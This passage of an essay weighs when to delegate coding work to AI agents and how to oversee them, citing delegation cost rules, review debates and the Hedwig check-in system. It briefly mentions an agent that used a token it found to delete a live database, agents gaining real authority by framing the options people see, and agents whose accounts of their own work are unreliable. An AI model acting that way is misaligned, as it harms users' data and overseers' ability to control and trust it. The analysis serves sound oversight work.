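The two AI judges in *Beyond Compilation* also overlapped. GPT-5.2 approved 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved all but 17 of those. Much of that agreement is legitimate, because most of the translations were right. But when an expert checked 70 translations from one system that both judges had approved, 3 were wrong. If that rate held for every system, both judges would have approved about 56 wrong translations, and the second judge would have caught at most 17 others.

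Checks are especially likely to share a mistake when one is based on the other. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty code. Most failed verification, as they should. When the verifier did accept faulty code, it was usually because the model had copied the fault into the specification, which happened in 82% of such cases with GPT-5.5. Writing the specification from the requirements, before the code exists, prevents this, though the specification and the code can still share a misreading of the requirements.

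Adding another check of the same kind helps only if it catches mistakes the others miss. Running a proof through several Lean kernels can protect against a bug in one of them, but they all check the same theorem statement, so none will detect that the statement is weaker than intended. Two models that both consider seven days a sensible cleanup period will both approve it, while someone who knows that users often take two weeks to notice a missing bookmark would object.

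## Which work should be delegated, and at what level?

Every check takes somebody's time, even if they read only a theorem or the expected answers in a test, and some mistakes still get past the checks. Delegating a job is worthwhile only if the checking and the missed mistakes together are less of a burden than doing the job by hand.

### A delegation rule, in hours

That gives a simple rule. Delegate when

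S + V + p × L < D

where S is the time needed to specify the job, V is the time needed to check the result, p is the chance that a serious error gets past the check, L is the time such an error would cost, and D is the time the job would take by hand.

The table applies the rule to two tasks, refactoring code (reorganising it without changing what it does) and changing a live database. All the figures are invented.

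| Hours | Refactor | Database change | Database change with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand (D) | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Specify (S) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check (V) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 5% × 20 = 1 | 2% × 500 = 10 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 |
| Total cost of delegating | 7 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Better choice | Delegate | Do it by hand | Delegate |

The refactor should be delegated, because even if the 20-hour loss were certain, delegating would take 26 hours instead of 40. Delegating the database change would take almost four times as many hours on average as doing it by hand, although the change looks safer to delegate because it is so much smaller. A backup that cuts the loss from 500 hours to 10 would make delegating the better choice, even though the agent would be just as likely to make the mistake.

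The backup has to work, as the PocketOS case shows, and a team that has never tried to restore from its backup doesn't know whether it does. In the example, delegating saves time over doing the work by hand only if the average loss from an error is under 75 hours (1.5 ÷ 0.02). If a failed restore loses the full 500 hours, the backup has to work at least 87% of the time.

The rule also wrongly assumes that people make no errors in their own work. If a person has a 2% chance of causing the same 500-hour loss, doing the database change by hand takes an expected 3 + 10 = 13 hours, and delegating takes slightly less even without a backup. The expected times are equal when the person's chance of error is 1.7%, and hardly anyone knows their own error rate that precisely.

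The agent's error rate, p, is no easier to establish. Without a backup, p would have to be below 0.3% for delegation to be worthwhile. An agent with a true rate of 2% would complete 50 database changes without an error 36% of the time, and it takes about 1,000 error-free changes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as its record accumulates. That should work well for frequent, minor mistakes, but for rare, serious ones it is usually quicker to reduce L than to measure p.

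### Choosing which decisions to keep

The same reasoning applies to single decisions within a job, and so to the level at which a person delegates. A developer could request the Trash folder with one sentence describing its purpose. S would be close to zero, but the agent would then choose the cleanup period, and the developer would have to find that choice in the plan or the code to correct it. Adding "keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days" takes a few seconds. Specifying how the database should mark a deleted bookmark takes much longer, because the developer has to study the code first, and a poor choice of method would mostly lead to rework. It makes sense for the developer to set the cleanup period and let the agent decide how to mark deleted bookmarks.

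A developer can also delegate writing the code but run it themselves. The agent writes the database migration and tests it on a scratch copy, then the developer runs it on the live database. This takes a few minutes, and the agent never needs access to real users' bookmarks. The migration could still contain a mistake, so the backup remains useful.

### Costs that don't appear in the hours

People who apply the rule will tend to count only their own time. They can overlook harm to users, such as lost bookmarks, and extra work for colleagues. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) describes a developer who can spend 27 minutes checking an agent's code or send it straight to a reviewer, who will take five hours either way. Skipping the check seems to save the developer time, but it makes the reviewer the first person to read the code.

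The rule also applies to one job at a time, but all the jobs compete for the same reviewers' time. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the significant lines of code in each human-submitted change at Meta rose 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Multiplied together, these increases suggest about three times as much code per developer. Houck cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. That is less than three hours of a 40-hour week, and checking the refactor alone takes four. Thirty jobs can each pass the rule even if nobody has time to check all thirty. If people then rush the checks, p rises for every job.

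Someone who does the refactor by hand also learns how the code works, which makes later changes easier to check. Delegating saves 33 hours now but may raise V and p on future jobs, as the experiment with planted errors suggests.

Finally, the loss of 10 hours is only an average. In 98% of cases the database change causes no loss, and in the other 2% 500 hours are lost, or about three months of one person's work. A large company can average that loss over many changes. A small one may not survive it, and should be more cautious than the rule suggests.

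### What Google DeepMind proposes

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) set out a much fuller framework for deciding what to delegate, in which either party can be a person or an AI agent. They list eleven characteristics of a task, several of which correspond to parts of the rule. Criticality is close to L, verifiability largely determines V, and reversibility determines how much of the loss remains after someone notices the error. For short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty, they expect the overhead of the framework's formal steps to outweigh the benefits.

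They propose that an agent should receive only the permissions its task requires, and that for high-stakes work those permissions should expire with the task. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only some of its own permissions. Limits like these could have saved PocketOS's database, because the token its agent found would not have allowed it to delete storage.

Tomašev and colleagues' scheme makes each agent responsible for the work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for all of it. The original user can't realistically audit every agent in a long chain, so the scheme also includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person in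 the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes that person can't control.

In an approach called contract-first decomposition, the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits the task further until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as a proof or a unit test.

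This is good advice for most of the Trash folder, but splitting the work won't produce a test for the right cleanup period. The framework lets the delegator assign such pieces to people. A harder problem is that every piece can pass its check while the whole is wrong. This could happen with the Trash folder if nobody made search one of the pieces.

They define trust as the delegator's own belief that an agent will respect both the stated constraints and the unstated intent, and reputation as the agent's public record. Greater trust justifies less checking. They note that an agent could build a flattering record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, so 1,000 clean edits to documentation would be weak evidence that it can safely change a database. They also suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could have done, so that they keep the skill to judge it. This takes more time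 now, in the hope that later checking will be better and take less effort.

The paper proposes the framework but includes no experiment. Parts of the framework assume markets in which agents bid for tasks and post a financial stake, which is very different from a developer handing a ticket to Codex. The advice on permissions and checks doesn't depend on those markets, so people could test it separately.

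### The right to approve and the power to decide

Many of these safeguards end with a person approving something. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why that approval can mean very little. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things, the boss is usually better off accepting the proposal.

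In their model, the boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. With effort, she learns what the projects are worth with probability E. He learns it with probability e. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. When she is informed, she picks her favourite. When only he is informed, she approves his. When neither is, they do nothing.

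Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer understands 10% of an agent's plans well enough to judge them, and that the agent finds a workable plan 90% of the time. Even though the developer has the right to reject every plan, their judgement settles only 10% of cases, while the agent's settles 81% (90% of the remaining 90%).

The formula also shows why people read less as agents improve. Before subtracting the effort involved, raising E brings a benefit of (1 − eα)B per unit. With e at 0.9, this is 0.28B when α is 0.8 and only about 0.15B when α is 0.95. A sensible person puts less effort into understanding proposals that are usually good, so real authority can pass to the agent without anyone deciding to hand it over. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have the same effect on a boss.

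The comparison has limits. In the model, the boss does best by approving blindly because the subordinate's favourite project is good for the boss on average. An agent's plan may not be good on average if it has even a small chance of wiping a live database. One of the paper's main arguments for giving a subordinate formal authority is that he will look harder for good projects if nobody can overrule him. An LLM agent has no obvious reason to respond that way, so a person gains less by giving up the right to decide.

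An agent that writes the plan also controls which alternatives the person sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that an AI system can acquire real authority by proposing the options, even if managers still sign off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores alone aren't enough, because they haven't reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The framework is for scientific research, but its conditions would suit code review equally well.

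### Does somebody have to read the code?

Programmers have spent much of 2026 debating whether a person must still read code to have that kind of control. Monperrus (2026) takes the most extreme position in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost, and that people who must review everything agents write can't keep up with the volume or provide meaningful assurance.

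Allspaw's *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026) replies that listing the functions of a review and automating each one misses what a reviewer contributes. If an experienced engineer can't understand a change, that confusion is a finding. A reviewer may also know that the service had an incident last Tuesday, or that the legal department has banned logging a certain field. An agent could use those facts if somebody wrote them down, but people often don't realise they know something relevant until they see the change.

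Osmani (2026) takes a middle position in *The Code Nobody Reads*, arguing that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that this person needn't read every line. How quickly a team can stop reading code depends on how much effort it takes to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. These are close to V and L in the delegation rule. Osmani says he isn't neutral, since he helps build a coding agent.

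Osmani's best evidence is that reading code was never as good at catching bugs as people assumed. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its existing process and caused incidents on claude.ai. It would still have missed the other two-thirds. Osmani also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. That supports his point, but it also means that a tool that finds bugs doesn't replace the teaching and shared context in the other 86%.

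The Claude Code team works much as he recommends. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team puts new features behind switches so it can turn them off quickly. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. With exactly double the changes and a 40% lower share, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Reverts also include only the mistakes somebody noticed. The team recognises that repairs may later take up the time saved on review, so it tracks incidents.

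In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) raises the strongest objection to Osmani's named owner, which is that an owner who doesn't understand the code owns it in name only. AI can't suffer consequences, so a person has to be accountable, and "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." When the system fails, somebody has to reason about it and fix it, and a named owner could easily have formal authority without the understanding to do so.

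People can understand a system without reading every line, through its design, its tests and its behaviour in use, though the evidence that delegation weakens understanding suggests they would have to work at it. The usual reply, that managers answer for plenty of work they haven't read, is weaker. A manager can normally question an employee who understands the work and has something to lose, while an agent's account of its own work is often unreliable. The financial stakes that Tomašev and colleagues propose wouldn't give the agent something to lose, because the money would belong to a person or company.

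Ewerlöf would let personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation go unread, and says the effort spent on reading should depend on risk, including how many people a failure would affect and how well the system contains it. Osmani would probably agree with most of that, since his *Agentic Code Review* (2026) distinguishes a solo developer with no users from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. They differ more over how much professional software can safely go unread, and Ewerlöf thinks most of it can't.

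Laycock (2026), in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, adds that building software is different from having it work in production. Almost every system now running was built by people experienced in building systems that way, and nobody has years of experience with one that agents built. She describes a week in which senior colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks had agents write all the code for an airline application and got about 80% of the way. The application ran, but its automated build and tests failed so often that she worried people would stop noticing failures, which would make a pass mean little too.

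Bun and Claude Code are partial answers to Laycock, since both are in heavy use. But Bun had an old version to copy, and neither has been through years of maintenance. The Thoughtworks experiment was also deliberately extreme, and the team hadn't yet worked out why the build kept failing. The cause could have been too many agents working at once, which a team can fix.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), a reply to Houck, Laycock argues for discussing designs before anyone builds them and reviewing code "by exception" rather than line by line, for example when a change crosses a security boundary or could cause widespread damage. The engineers in the airline experiment spent about two-thirds of their time at a whiteboard and a third improving the agents' harness. They still decided the purpose, requirements and plan, and delegated the levels below to the agents.

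### Hedwig: different oversight for different actions

Reviewing by exception needs some way to recognise the exceptions. Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to stop and ask. They had surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig does the following:

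1. It applies fixed rules that the developer has written, such as never writing to the folder of production settings.
2. A small statistical model scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect, past approvals and refusals, and the agent's confidence.
3. In the paper's demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for inspection afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

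Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 edits. An AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to approve four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

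The comparison used simulated developers and one run per condition, and Hedwig started with 60 training examples that Claude Code didn't have. Still, the result suggests that a harness can enforce a preference more reliably than an instruction the model may overlook.

Some of what Hedwig learns is worrying. In tests with three simulated developers, it learned to give more weight to the agent's confidence for all three, although an agent can be confident and wrong. By the paper's definition of its scores, the cautious developer's history also made Hedwig more willing to approve risky types of change. That is the opposite of what a cautious history should do, and it may be an error in the paper's description. Approvals that developers give because they are tired could also mislead Hedwig.

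Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether anyone could reverse a change. In the database example, the time lost is either 11.5 hours or 1.7 hours, depending on whether anyone could.
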